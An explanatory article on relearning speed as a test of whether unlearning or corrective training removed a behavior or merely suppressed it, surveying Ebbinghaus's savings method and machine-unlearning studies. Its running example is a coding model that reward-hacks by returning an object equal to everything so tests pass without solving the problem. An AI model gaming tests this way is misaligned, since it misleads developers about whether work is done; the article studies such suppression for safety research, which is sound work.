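# Relearning speed as a test of whether a learned behavior was removed or only suppressed

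## The question, and the idea of savings in relearning

Relearning speed is a test of whether training has removed a behavior from an AI model or only stopped the model from showing it. A researcher retrains the model to show the behavior, counts the training steps until it returns, and compares that count with the number a similar model needs to learn the behavior for the first time. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same idea in the 1880s to look for traces of things he had learned by heart and then forgotten.

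### A coding model that cheats its tests

A company training a language model to write software starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text and code. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, where the model learns to imitate example outputs, in this case good answers to programming requests. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model samples outputs, these are scored, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, and it is easy to automate for code because the company can run each program against tests and give reward when they pass.

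Many such tests check that the program's answer equals the right answer. Suppose the model discovers that it can return an object that counts as equal to everything, which takes only a few lines of Python to define. Every equality check then passes, and the model gets full reward without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward works instead of doing the intended task. RL strengthens whatever scores well, so the model soon uses the trick everywhere.

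The company notices and trains the model until the trick no longer appears in any trial. This corrective training might be supervised fine-tuning on honest solutions, or more RL with the loophole closed. The company then has to decide whether to release the model, or perhaps train it further on new tasks, some of which may have tests with the same flaw.

The question is whether corrective training suppressed the trick or removed it from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If the trick was suppressed, it no longer appears in the model's behavior, but what produced it is still largely in the weights. If it was removed, the weights no longer contain what the model had learned about the trick, and in that respect they resemble the weights of a model that never found it. Training could also have removed only part of what was learned. The difference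 matters in practice because a little careless training might revive a suppressed trick, while the model would have to discover a removed one again.

Watching the corrected model work will not settle the matter. Both hypotheses predict the same honest code, and a longer run of honest code fits both of them equally well. (A relapse would count against removal, but the company has seen none.)

Researchers in machine unlearning, which is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, ran into the same difficulty early. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, imagined a system for reading handwritten digits whose owner wants it to forget the number 9. The owner deletes the output for 9, and the system now answers every picture of a 9 with some digit from 0 to 8. It may still hold all its information about 9s and merely suppress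 it in the output. A few months later Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, gave the point a mathematical form. Write I(data; outputs) for the mutual information between the forgotten data and the model's outputs, roughly how much an observer of the outputs can learn about the data. Then

I(data; outputs) ≤ I(data; weights).

Training data affects a network's outputs only through its weights, so the outputs can't reveal more about the data than the weights contain, and can easily reveal less. In a deep network, many different weight settings give the same outputs on every test example, and which of these settings the network has can depend on training data that its behavior no longer reflects.

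Experiments suggest that the gap can be wide. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) compares the accuracy of a network's output with that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations to test what information they encode. In one setting, after an unlearning method called SCRUB, output accuracy on the forgotten material was 0%, but the probe still reached about 75%. With another method, UNSIR, the figures were about 0.5% and 85%. The probe results need careful interpretation because the probe is itself trained, and it might do fairly well even on the activations of a network that had never seen the material. Still, an output accuracy of zero is poor evidence that the information is gone.

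### Savings in people and animals

The same question arises with human memory. In his 1885 monograph *Memory*, Ebbinghaus described how ideas left to themselves come back less and less often, until a person can recall them only in part, even with effort. Roediger (1985) recounts Ebbinghaus's example of a poem that someone learns by heart and half a year later cannot recall at all. Testing only whether the person can recite the poem would reveal nothing more. But if relearning the poem takes less work than learning it the first time, some trace of it must have survived.

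Ebbinghaus used "savings" to mean the proportion of work saved when relearning something. In a simple example from Murre and Dros (2015), *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, a list takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, so the savings are 5 out of 25, or 20%. Ebbinghaus, who tested only himself, learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables, waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and learned them again. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment, with Dros spending about 70 hours on his own lists, and got a similar forgetting curve.

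Savings can show how much of a memory remains as well as whether any remains. In another experiment, Ebbinghaus varied how many times he went through a set of lists on the first day and timed how long he needed to master them on the second. He needed 1,270 seconds with no first-day study, 1,167 after 8 repetitions, and 454 after 64. In *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, Murre and Chessa (2022) reanalyzed this experiment and proved that if the strength of a memory grows in proportion to study time, savings equals the fraction of the original strength that remains, however well the person first learned the material. Using the savings of 0.337 after 24 hours that Ebbinghaus had reported separately, they predicted the second-day times and accounted for 99.75% of the variance without fitting any parameter to those times.

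Psychologists nevertheless largely gave up the method, for reasons that Murre and Chessa list and that carry over rather well to AI models. People get better at memorizing nonsense syllables with practice, so relearning a list quickly may reflect skill at the task rather than memory of that list. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of code may pick up any coding habit quickly. Scores were also unreliable when learners had to recite the list perfectly, and a lower threshold, such as 50% or 80% correct, worked better. Finally, the size of the savings has a definite meaning only if learning proceeds at a steady rate. Otherwise, savings of 40% need not indicate twice as much memory as savings of 20%.

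Research on animals gives another reason to expect that a response survives after it disappears. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone followed by a shock and learns to freeze at the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock until the freezing fades, a procedure called extinction. If the tone and shock are paired again, the rat relearns the response faster than it first learned it. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) lists this faster relearning among the standard conditioning effects that its model of cortical neurons reproduces.

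Extinguished fear also returns with no new pairing of tone and shock, after a long delay or after a shock on its own. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, give the usual explanation that extinction teaches the animal a new association and leaves the old one mostly intact. On their account, the animal infers two hidden causes, a dangerous one that was active during the shocks and a safe one that took over when they stopped. It infers a second cause because the change is abrupt. They modeled an earlier experiment in which Gershman and colleagues phased out the shocks gradually, giving them to rats on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 of a 24-trial extinction session. Less fear came back than after ordinary extinction, including in a test 30 days later. Extinction was far less successful when the rats received the same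 number of shocks but at increasing frequency over the session. The experiment measured the return of fear rather than the speed of relearning, and it studied rats rather than language models. But it suggests that two subjects can show equally little fear after extinction and still differ in what they retain, depending on how extinction was done.

### Savings in small neural networks

Psychologists who modeled memory with neural networks applied the savings test to their networks. In the late 1980s they were worried about "catastrophic interference", in which a network that learns a second task seems to lose the first one completely. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, trained a small network on sums involving 1, then on sums involving 2, until it got most of the first set wrong. They pointed out that its weights might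 still hold information about the first set, and that Ebbinghaus's method could reveal it. So they trained the network on a mixture of the old sums with 1 and new sums with 3. If the network had unlearned the old sums, it should have learned both sets at the same rate. Instead, it made significantly fewer errors on the old sums over the first 25 passes through the mixture. Control networks trained only on the mixture showed no significant difference between the two sets, so the sums with 1 were not simply easier.

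Within three passes the network went from 12.5% to 86.3% correct on the old sums, and after five it was at 97.5%. Over those five passes it did about equally well on the sums with 3, which it had never practiced. It did better on the old sums only over the longer stretch. The steep early climb therefore proves little by itself. It is also nothing like the steady learning that Murre and Chessa's proof requires.

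Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a network 100 random pairings of inputs and outputs, disturbed its weights by teaching it 5 unrelated pairings, and then retrained it on only some of the original 100. The network also improved on the pairings left out of the retraining, at first by nearly as much as on the retrained ones, even when the retraining covered just 10 of the 100. Because the pairings were random, the network could not have inferred the omitted ones from the retrained ones. Hinton and Sejnowski first described this effect in 1986.

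Their explanation is that each connection helps to store many pairings. Retraining on some pairings pushes all the weights back toward their earlier values, which also improves the rest. Hinton and Plaut illustrated this with a network of two weights, whose values can be drawn as a point on a plane. The weight settings that get the first pairing right form a line, those that get the second right form another, and the trained network sits where the lines cross. If the point is moved away in a random direction and then slightly toward the first line, more often than not it also gets closer to the second. For a simple network that has learned 100 pairings and retrains on 50, they calculated that an unretrained pairing should at first improve about 94% as much as a retrained one.

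The improvement could be ordinary generalization, which does not depend on the original learning, or recovery, which does. Atkins and Murre separated the two in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998). In networks with a hidden layer between input and output, they found recovery with no generalization at all, and recovery was greater the further the weights moved back toward their old values. In *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), Stone and Jupp proved for linear networks that relearning part of a forgotten set is more likely than not to help with the rest, and that relearning old items restores more, on average, than learning the same number of new ones. They described the recovery in the earlier simulations as usually small and transient, and warned that their own proofs may not apply to some nonlinear networks. Today's language models are nonlinear and much larger, so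 this work gives a reason to expect savings in them but does not estimate how much.

### Relearning time enters machine unlearning

Interest in making networks forget on purpose came largely from privacy law. *Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that a "right to be forgotten" can oblige a developer to remove someone's data from a trained model, and that the straightforward way to do this is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. This is slow and expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu et al., 2024) states that a shortcut should produce a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the data.

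In 2019, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto set a strict standard for forgetting. An attacker who holds the network's weights may compute anything from them, and every such computation, which they called a readout function, must give the same results as it would on a network that never had the data. One readout they listed is the time it takes to fine-tune the network on a given set of examples. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) turns this into a standard check. It fine-tunes both the scrubbed model and one retrained without the forgotten examples on data that includes those examples, then counts the iterations each needs to learn them. After ideal forgetting, the two counts should be comparable. Ebbinghaus compared a learner with his own earlier self, whereas this check compares the scrubbed model with a second model that never had the lesson, which later work calls a never-taught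 model or an oracle.

### The inference and where it is weak

Suppose we train the corrected coding model to use the equality trick again, and train a comparison model to use it for the first time. If the corrected model learns the trick much sooner, its weights probably still contained something it had learned about the trick before.

One weakness of the test is that "sooner" means nothing without a suitable comparison. For a set of private photographs, the right comparison model is at least easy to describe, since it is the one that training without the photographs would have produced. The right comparison is harder to define for the equality trick, which the model found by itself during RL. The model may have seen plenty of code that redefines equality during pretraining, so a model that has never cheated might also learn the trick in very few steps.

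The reverse inference, that slow relearning means the trick was removed, is also weak. Corrective training may have pushed the probability of the trick far below what it would be in a model that was never taught it. That probability then has to rise further, so the corrected model could take longer to relearn the trick even though its weights still contain everything it needs to write that code.

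## How the test is run and scored

To run the relearning test on the corrected coding model, a researcher needs a comparison model that never learned the equality trick and a way to train both models to use the trick. Most choices in designing the test can change the result, so the researcher should make them before either run starts.

### Setting up the two runs

The researcher first decides what counts as the behavior and how to measure it. This is fairly easy for the equality trick, since a script can calculate the share of the model's sampled solutions that contain an object that compares equal to everything.

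Knowledge is harder to measure. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined a model called Who's Harry Potter, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. Its makers scored it on "Familiarity", a test in which the model continues a Harry Potter prompt and GPT-4 gives credit for names and details from the books that weren't in the prompt. The unlearned model scored 77% below the original. But when Lynch and colleagues gave both models trivia questions, the unlearned one did about as well as the original. They suspected that Familiarity favored the method, because the score rises when the model uses Harry Potter terms, which the method trains it to avoid. A relearning curve based on Familiarity would therefore partly reflect the model starting to use those terms again, whether or not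 the knowledge had been removed.

Next comes the threshold, the level at which the behavior counts as having returned, say half of all sampled solutions. A threshold of 100% would be a poor choice because a few stubborn problems could delay it almost indefinitely. (Perfect recitation made savings scores unreliable in people too.)

Next, the researcher chooses what to retrain on. They can train both models on finished solutions that use the trick, or return both to RL with the hackable reward (the flawed tests that the trick satisfies) and wait for the trick to appear. For forgotten facts, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method as fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten material or on something related to it. The fine-tuning changes either all the weights or only a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter.

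Which unlearning method looks better can depend on how similar the retraining data are to the forgotten material. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods that push a model's outputs away from the forgotten text generally hold up better when the retraining uses part of that text, while methods that disrupt the model's internal representations hold up better when it uses an unrelated task. Retraining can restore forgotten material even when the data contain none of it. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), image classifiers that had unlearned certain examples were trained further on only the other examples, and their accuracy on the forgotten ones rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. A network that had never seen the forgotten examples stayed at 50%.

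A relearning test is misleading if the retraining text contains the answers to the evaluation questions, because even a model with no trace of the old knowledge will improve by learning them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) points out that earlier relearning studies, including the one by Lynch and colleagues, did not examine this overlap.

Both models then train with the same optimizer, batch size and data, and the researcher pauses training at short intervals to measure the behavior. The researcher repeats both runs with several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and several random seeds, which change the order of the data and the outputs the model samples. Chance has a large effect in RL because training can't strengthen the behavior until the model has produced it at least once.

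### Relearning time, speed-up and savings

Write b(t) for the measured level of the behavior after t training steps, and θ for the threshold. The relearning time T is the first step at which the model reaches the threshold:

T = min { t : b(t) ≥ θ }

Call this T_corrected for the corrected model and T_control for the comparison model (for which it is really a learning time, since that model is learning the behavior for the first time). Two scores compare them:

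speed-up = T_control / T_corrected

savings = 1 − T_corrected / T_control

In an experiment on models corrected for reward hacking, the corrected model reached the threshold after 22 steps and the comparison model, which was learning the behavior for the first time, after 164. The speed-up is 164/22, or about 7.5. The savings are 1 − 22/164, or about 87%, which means that the corrected model needed 87% fewer steps.

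The two scores contain the same information, because savings equal 1 − 1/speed-up. But savings can make large differences in speed-up look small, since a tenfold speed-up gives savings of 90% and a hundredfold speed-up gives 99%. If the corrected model learns more slowly than the comparison model, savings are negative and have no lower limit.

Both scores depend on how often the researcher measures. If the researcher in the example measured every 20 steps, they would record 40 and 180 steps, and the speed-up would fall from 7.5 to 4.5. Runs can also end too early. If training stops at step 500 before the comparison model reaches the threshold, the researcher knows only that the speed-up is more than 22, and should report it as a lower bound.

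Early unlearning papers used relearning time mainly to show that an unlearning method had worked. In *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) counted the epochs, or full passes through the training data, that an image classifier needed to relearn a forgotten class. Their method, UNSIR, creates noise that maximizes the network's error on that class. It trains the network for one epoch at a high learning rate on this noise and some images from the other classes, then repairs the damage with another epoch on images from the other classes. They wanted the relearn time to be "substantially high", as a sign that the network had actually forgotten the class.

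A high count is weaker evidence of removal than this suggests. After unlearning with UNSIR, among other methods, a linear probe could still classify most of the forgotten material. And if a network takes longer to relearn a class than a network that never saw it takes to learn it, forgetting alone can't explain the difference. Unlearning may have made the network worse at learning in general, or made the old answers less likely than they would be in a model that was never taught them (over-suppression).

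Different starting levels can bias the comparison even without over-suppression. Suppose the corrected coding model still uses the trick in 2% of its samples and the comparison model never does. The corrected model then gets rewarded examples from the first step of RL, while the comparison model gets none until it happens to sample the trick, so part of any speed-up comes from the higher starting rate. The researcher should at least report b(0) for both models, and could also count steps between two fixed levels, such as from 10% to 50%. But this second count leaves out the rise to 10%, where a surviving trace of the trick might have most of its effect.

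The choice of threshold can also change which model looks faster. Suppose the corrected model reaches 30% after 10 steps and 80% after 200, while the comparison model takes 60 steps to reach 30% and 120 to reach 80%. The corrected model is six times as fast at the lower threshold but slower at the higher one. Hetherington and Seidenberg's network showed a milder version of this problem, since its advantage on the old sums appeared only over a longer stretch. Reporting relearning times at several thresholds, or the whole curve, would reveal such a crossing.

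### Fixed budgets and areas under the curve

A researcher can also train both models for a fixed number of steps K and compare b(K), the level of the behavior each has reached, instead of measuring how long the behavior takes to return. This requires less evaluation because each model is measured only once, at the end.

Lynch and colleagues used this version. They fine-tuned both Who's Harry Potter and the original Llama 2 on excerpts from the first three books, using 800 sentences in one experiment and 8,000 in another, or about 1% and 10% of the whole series. After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model's Familiarity came close to the original's score before any fine-tuning. It was still lower than the original's score after the same fine-tuning, which is not surprising because the original started with more than four times the Familiarity.

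The experiment shows that a moderate amount of text can undo much of the visible forgetting. It does not show that the model relearned faster than a model that had never read the books would have learned, because Lynch and colleagues had no such model. They note that Familiarity requires knowledge of the entire series, and the excerpts covered only the first three books. But any model that trains on 8,000 sentences about Harry, Ron and Hermione will pick up names that earn credit. Giving a never-taught model the same fine-tuning would have shown how much of the rise was new learning.

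The choice of K affects the result, as the choice of threshold does. If K is very small, neither model has improved yet, and if it is very large, both have reached the maximum score. In the example with 22 and 164 steps, a researcher who looked only at step 5 or step 1,000 could well conclude that the two models were alike.

An area score avoids picking out one point on the curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the model's remaining error on the forgotten data over the whole course of relearning:

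delay = Σ [ error(t) − best error ], summed from t = 0 to K

The best error here is the error of a model fully trained on the forgotten data. A model that relearns quickly soon adds little further error, so its delay is small. Tran and Woo object that some earlier studies measured relearning time in seconds, which they consider a poor measure of the learning itself. The number of seconds also depends on the computer used.

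The area avoids the threshold but depends heavily on where the model starts, as Tran and Woo's own analysis makes clear. They prove that for gradient descent on a convex loss, with a suitable step size,

delay ≤ κ × (starting loss − best loss)

where κ, the condition number, is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss and measures how hard the problem is for gradient descent. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bound is no guarantee for them, but it does identify the two things that the score mixes together. One is how hard the forgotten data are to relearn, and the other is how badly the model does on them to begin with.

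Two models that relearn at the same rate can get different scores if they start with different errors. For example, consider two models whose error after t steps is e₀·exp(−kt), with the same k, where one starts with an error of 0.5 and the other with an error of 1. If the best error is zero and training continues long enough, the area is about e₀/k, so the second model's delay is twice as long. The time to reach an error of 0.1 is ln(e₀/0.1)/k, which is only about 43% longer for the second model. An unlearning method could therefore get a high delay just by making the model's answers very wrong, without making them any harder to correct.

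### Learning rates and very small counts

Each of these scores comes from one training run at one learning rate, and the wrong rate can hide fast relearning. If the rate is too low, a suppressed behavior may barely change within the training budget. If it is too high, training may damage the model before the behavior can return. Lynch and colleagues used a single rate. Doing so is especially risky when testing methods built to defeat fine-tuning, which may work at the rates their designers tried and fail at others.

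Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore retrained each model at several learning rates and took the best result from any of them at each step:

b*(t) = the largest b(t) over all learning rates tried

In one experiment, they trained a small language model on English and Korean, then trained it to match the outputs of a second model that had learned only English, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps and measured their error in predicting Korean text. The fastest curve for each model, b*(t), was therefore the lowest error at each step across all learning rates. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the other model learned it, both on the fastest curves and at every learning rate they tried. Comparing the models at each rate is a useful check because b*(t) combines pieces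 of different runs and may not match any single run.

The learning-rate sweep has to be the same for both models. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of runs, so a corrected model run at ten learning rates would have an unfair advantage over a comparison model run at three.

When relearning is very fast, the step counts are too small to compare. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a transformer of about 810,000 parameters to complete a text with a secret, such as a five-digit number. They edited different parts of the network to suppress the secret, then retrained it on the secret until it gave the secret a probability above 0.90. Recovery took one step after an edit to the value matrices (part of the attention mechanism), two after an edit to the embeddings, and three after an edit to the feedforward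 layers, whether or not the value matrices were also edited. The unedited model took two steps.

Taken literally, these counts would mean that a model with damaged value matrices relearned the secret twice as fast as a model that had never lost it. The unedited model should not have needed any steps, and Rupa and Andy do not explain why it did. Differences of one or two steps are too small to rank the edits. Rupa and Andy also conclude more broadly that a secret which returns in one step was never removed, and their linear probe supports this. But their relearning test did not include a model that had never been taught the secret, and such a model might also memorize one short string in a few steps.

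They did include such a control in another test, where they trained on background text that never contained the secret. Over 50 steps the edited model never gave the secret a probability above 0.0026, and a randomly initialized network stayed below 0.016. Neither reached 0.90, so this test gives no relearning times from which to calculate a speed-up.

A lower learning rate would spread the recovery over more steps and make the step counts easier to compare. This conflicts with the rule of reporting the fastest curve, but a researcher can use the sweep to find how soon the behavior can return and slower runs at matched learning rates to compare the two models.

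## Choosing comparison models and controls

Suppose the corrected coding model goes back to using the equality trick in half of its solutions after 20 steps of retraining. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that nobody can tell from such a number whether the information was hidden or removed, because relearning time has no reliable baseline. They instead retrain the model on some forgotten facts and test it on others. The more direct remedy is to give other models the same retraining and use their relearning times as a baseline. The choice of models determines which explanations of a fast return the researcher can rule out.

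### What each comparison can rule out

The comparison that takes the least work is with the untouched base model, a copy saved before the hacking began. If it needs 160 steps, the trick is not equally easy for every model with this pretraining. But the corrected model has had a lot of other training since that copy was saved, and some of it may have made the model quicker to pick up coding habits in general. The figures of 22 and 164 steps used earlier come from a comparison of this kind in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), where the corrected model had already been through about 260 steps of RL that the base model had not.

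The base model also lacks things that the corrected model should keep. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models two sets of invented facts together, one to forget later and one to keep. They measured loss as the negative log-probability of the right answer, so lower is better. On the facts to keep, the base model had a loss of 6.6, compared with 2.4 for a model that had learned only those facts. Going back to the base model would therefore remove both sets of facts.

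A never-taught model avoids this because it goes through the same training except for the target lesson. Yang and Yeung built theirs by replaying the training data without the facts to be forgotten.

Comparison with a never-taught model can change the verdict on an unlearning method. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to revive forgotten classes in image classifiers without any images. They froze everything except the last layer and generated random points in that layer's input feature space. They labeled the points the layer was least sure about as the forgotten class, then retrained the layer on these and on points it had classified confidently. With several unlearning methods, the forgotten class came back substantially. But a network that has never seen a dog may still have features that distinguish dogs from cats and horses, so it could also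 learn the class easily. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a network retrained without the class, and only some of the methods still had a positive score.

Whether an unlearned model relearns more or less than a never-taught one can depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) reports a test in which image-generating models that had unlearned a class got 50 steps of retraining on 20 examples. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced less of the class than a never-taught model given the same retraining, but on photographs of faces, every unlearned model produced more. These were single runs, so the sizes of the differences may not be reliable.

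*Machine Unlearning* describes a score called the Anamnesis Index, which uses the never-taught model as its baseline. The index is the unlearned model's relearning time divided by the never-taught model's learning time, which equals one minus the savings. The material counts as relearned once accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the original. A value near 1 suggests effective unlearning, and a value well below 1 suggests that some information remains.

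The uncorrected model still shows the behavior, so it has nothing to relearn and can't serve as a baseline for relearning speed. Testing it does confirm that there was something to remove and that the measurement can detect it. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) describes an earlier, unpublished analysis in which an error in padding the prompts lowered a model's measured accuracy on a set of facts to 38%. With the error fixed, the same model got all of them right. Someone who had tested only an unlearned model could have mistaken the missing 62% for successful forgetting.

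Researchers also need a model in which they have hidden knowledge themselves, because none of these comparisons shows whether the test can detect suppressed knowledge. Deeb and Roger made one using invented people with random years of birth. They taught a language model these facts while freezing the second half of its layers, so the first half had to store them. The model reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half and ran the unlearning on the second. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Their retraining test brought it back to 83%. A model that had never learned any of these facts reached at most 31% in the same kind of test.

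### Testing the tests on models with known contents

Kaleem used a never-taught model, an uncorrected model and models with hidden knowledge in one experiment to check several tests for leftover knowledge. The facts were the birth cities of 156 invented people, drawn from twelve cities such as Paris, Cairo and Oslo, so guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time. The model was supposed to forget the birth cities of 48 people and remember those of 60. The other 48 people were controls whom no model learned about. Kaleem ran the experiment on two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million).

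Kaleem called the models with known contents anchors. The present anchor learned all 108 people to near-perfect accuracy and never went through unlearning. The absent anchors are three never-taught models, trained from the same base model with different random seeds on only the 60 people to remember. The suppressed anchors resemble Deeb and Roger's model. Kaleem made them by running unlearning on only the upper layers of the present anchor, either the last layer or roughly the top quarter. The frozen layers compute exactly what they did before, so they still encode whatever they encoded about the cities.

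He then compared the anchors with models produced by three ordinary unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. Gradient difference increases the error on the forgotten facts while keeping it low on the others. RMU pushes the network's internal activations on the forgotten material in a random direction.

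Unlearning usually damages a model somewhat, so comparing models with different amounts of damage would confuse forgetting with damage. Kaleem therefore took each model at a matched operating point, the earliest checkpoint where it got at most 15% of the forgotten cities right, kept at least 80% of the present anchor's accuracy on the remembered ones, and had a perplexity at most 1.2 times the present anchor's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

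The suppressed anchors met these conditions easily, but most of the real methods were harder to get within them. Gradient difference did not meet them on either model. RMU met them only on Qwen3, and then barely and after extra training. NPO met them with two of three seeds on GPT-2, but on Qwen3 Kaleem had to relax the perplexity limit to 1.35 to include all three seeds.

To measure how well each test separates two models, Kaleem used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each test gives one score per forgotten person, such as how well a probe can find that person's city in the model's activations. Pick one person's score from the model under examination and one from the never-taught model, both at random. Then

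AUROC = P(examined score is higher) + ½ P(the scores are equal).

An AUROC of 0.5 means the test does not distinguish the two models, and 1 means every score from the examined model is higher than every score from the comparison model. A value near 0 also indicates good separation, but the examined model's scores are generally lower.

Judged by their answers, the suppressed anchors were barely distinguishable from the never-taught model. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, including on questions with new wording. The internal tests and the relearning test did better. Besides a linear probe, Kaleem used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see what it would predict from there. His relearning test is a fixed-budget version. It fine-tunes the model on half of the forgotten people and measures the gain in accuracy on the other half, against a control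 run that fine-tunes on people no model has learned about. These are the AUROCs against the never-taught model, with ranges covering both language models:

| Test | Suppressed anchors | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |

All three tests detect the knowledge in the suppressed anchors, but they disagree on the real unlearning methods. After NPO or RMU, a probe finds little more about the forgotten cities than it finds in the never-taught model, which suggests that the facts are gone. But the relearning gains are higher than the never-taught model's, which suggests that some trace of them remains. Kaleem concludes that these methods remove what a linear probe can read while leaving whatever makes relearning fast, and that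 chance-level probe accuracy alone is not a good reason to stop unlearning.

The evidence for this is strong for RMU but weaker for NPO. On Qwen3, the relearning AUROCs for NPO are 0.58 to 0.61, about the same as some of the probe AUROCs that Kaleem reads as "gone". With 48 people in each group, chance can move an AUROC about 0.1 away from 0.5. All three NPO seeds gave AUROCs on the same side of 0.5, but Kaleem compared them with the same never-taught model, so an oddity in that model would affect all three. He ran the relearning test on only one of his three never-taught models and acknowledges that the test therefore has no noise estimate of its own.

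Kaleem's case for NPO rests more on a second scale, which sets the never-taught model (the absent anchor) at 0 and the model that kept the knowledge (the present anchor) at 1. On Qwen3, the NPO models score 0.01 to 0.11 by the probe at about three-quarters depth and 0.70 to 0.84 by relearning gain. But by relearning gain, RMU scores 3.2 and the suppressed anchors score 1.3 to 3.2, all above the present anchor. This is probably because the present anchor already answers almost every question correctly and has little room to improve. Kaleem warns that this scale is unstable when the present and absent anchors score nearly the same.

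Anchors can also show that a test is bad. Kaleem had earlier counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts only if the model's activations moved at least 1.5 times as far for forgotten people as for control people. Kaleem then found that LEACE, a method that provably erases all linear information about the city, failed this test at every layer of GPT-2. On Qwen3, a suppressed anchor passed even though its lower 27 layers had not changed.

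The models in this experiment are small and each fact is a single word, so the AUROCs may not hold for larger models or for behaviors like reward hacking. The suppressed anchors also hide knowledge in only one way, beneath altered upper layers. A test that detects knowledge in the anchors might miss knowledge that an unlearning method hides differently.

### Over-suppression

Kaleem's least demanding test, which needs no retraining or access to the weights, compares the log-probability each model gives to the correct city. This is measured in nats, and a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The never-taught GPT-2 averaged −9.0 nats, while a model that spread its guesses evenly over the twelve cities would average about −2.5, so calculating the chance level could not have replaced testing a never-taught model here.

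The unlearned models scored far below the never-taught model's −9.0 nats. The two NPO models averaged −33 and −36 nats, and the two suppressed anchors averaged −46 and −28. At −36 nats, the correct city is about 500 billion times less likely than under the never-taught model. On Qwen3, where the never-taught model averaged −11.4 nats, the NPO models were 23 to 46 nats lower and the RMU model was 8 nats lower. The AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model on both architectures, including those that appeared clean on the probes.

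This is over-suppression. Training that lowers the probability of an answer does not necessarily stop at the level of a model that never learned it. Some of the drop is general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of the correct city by 10 to 17 nats for the control people, whom no model had learned about. The drop for the forgotten people was larger still, by 13 to 32 nats on Qwen3 and by 8 to 10 on GPT-2.

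Over-suppression slows relearning, and it may also be a trace of the knowledge. By Deeb and Roger's definition, training has removed a fact only if the weights would be the same, apart from randomness, had the answer been different. If unlearning makes a person's true city less likely than all the others, anyone who knows this can find the right answer by picking the least likely city.

Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung as having found the same gap, but the cited figure shows the opposite of over-suppression. In models that had passed another common test of unlearning, the loss was 2.82 nats "below the never-learned level". A lower loss means a higher probability, so those models still knew the facts. Yang and Yeung do report a matching result for NPO and a related method, gradient ascent, which both raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the never-taught model's.

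But normal log-probabilities don't show that the knowledge is gone. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores that set the probability of the answers meant to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, this brought the probabilities close enough to the never-taught level to pass all of the researchers' output-based tests, even though the models still had the knowledge. Yang and Yeung point out that detecting such a model would require relearning or access to its internals.

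### A two-by-two design for reward hacking

Kaleem's never-taught models did not go through unlearning, so comparing them with an NPO model can't establish whether a difference in relearning comes from knowledge that NPO left behind or from something else NPO did to the network. Lee and colleagues addressed this problem in their experiment on English and Korean. They trained both a model that had once known Korean and a randomly initialized network to match the outputs of the same English-only model. The randomly initialized network then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They got the same result when the skills to forget were multiplication and division. So matching by itself does not make a network quick to learn the forgotten material.

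A similar control is possible for reward hacking. Starting from copies of one base model, the researcher trains some with RL on the hackable reward and others on a patched reward, which is the same reward with the exploit closed. Half of each group then goes through the corrective training, and the other half does not. This gives four kinds of model:

| First stage | Without corrective training | With corrective training |
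|---|---|---|
| RL on the hackable reward | Uncorrected hacker | Corrected hacker |
| RL on the patched reward | Honest model | Never-hacking control |

The researcher then trains all the models with RL on the same hackable reward and counts the steps until the trick appears in half the samples.

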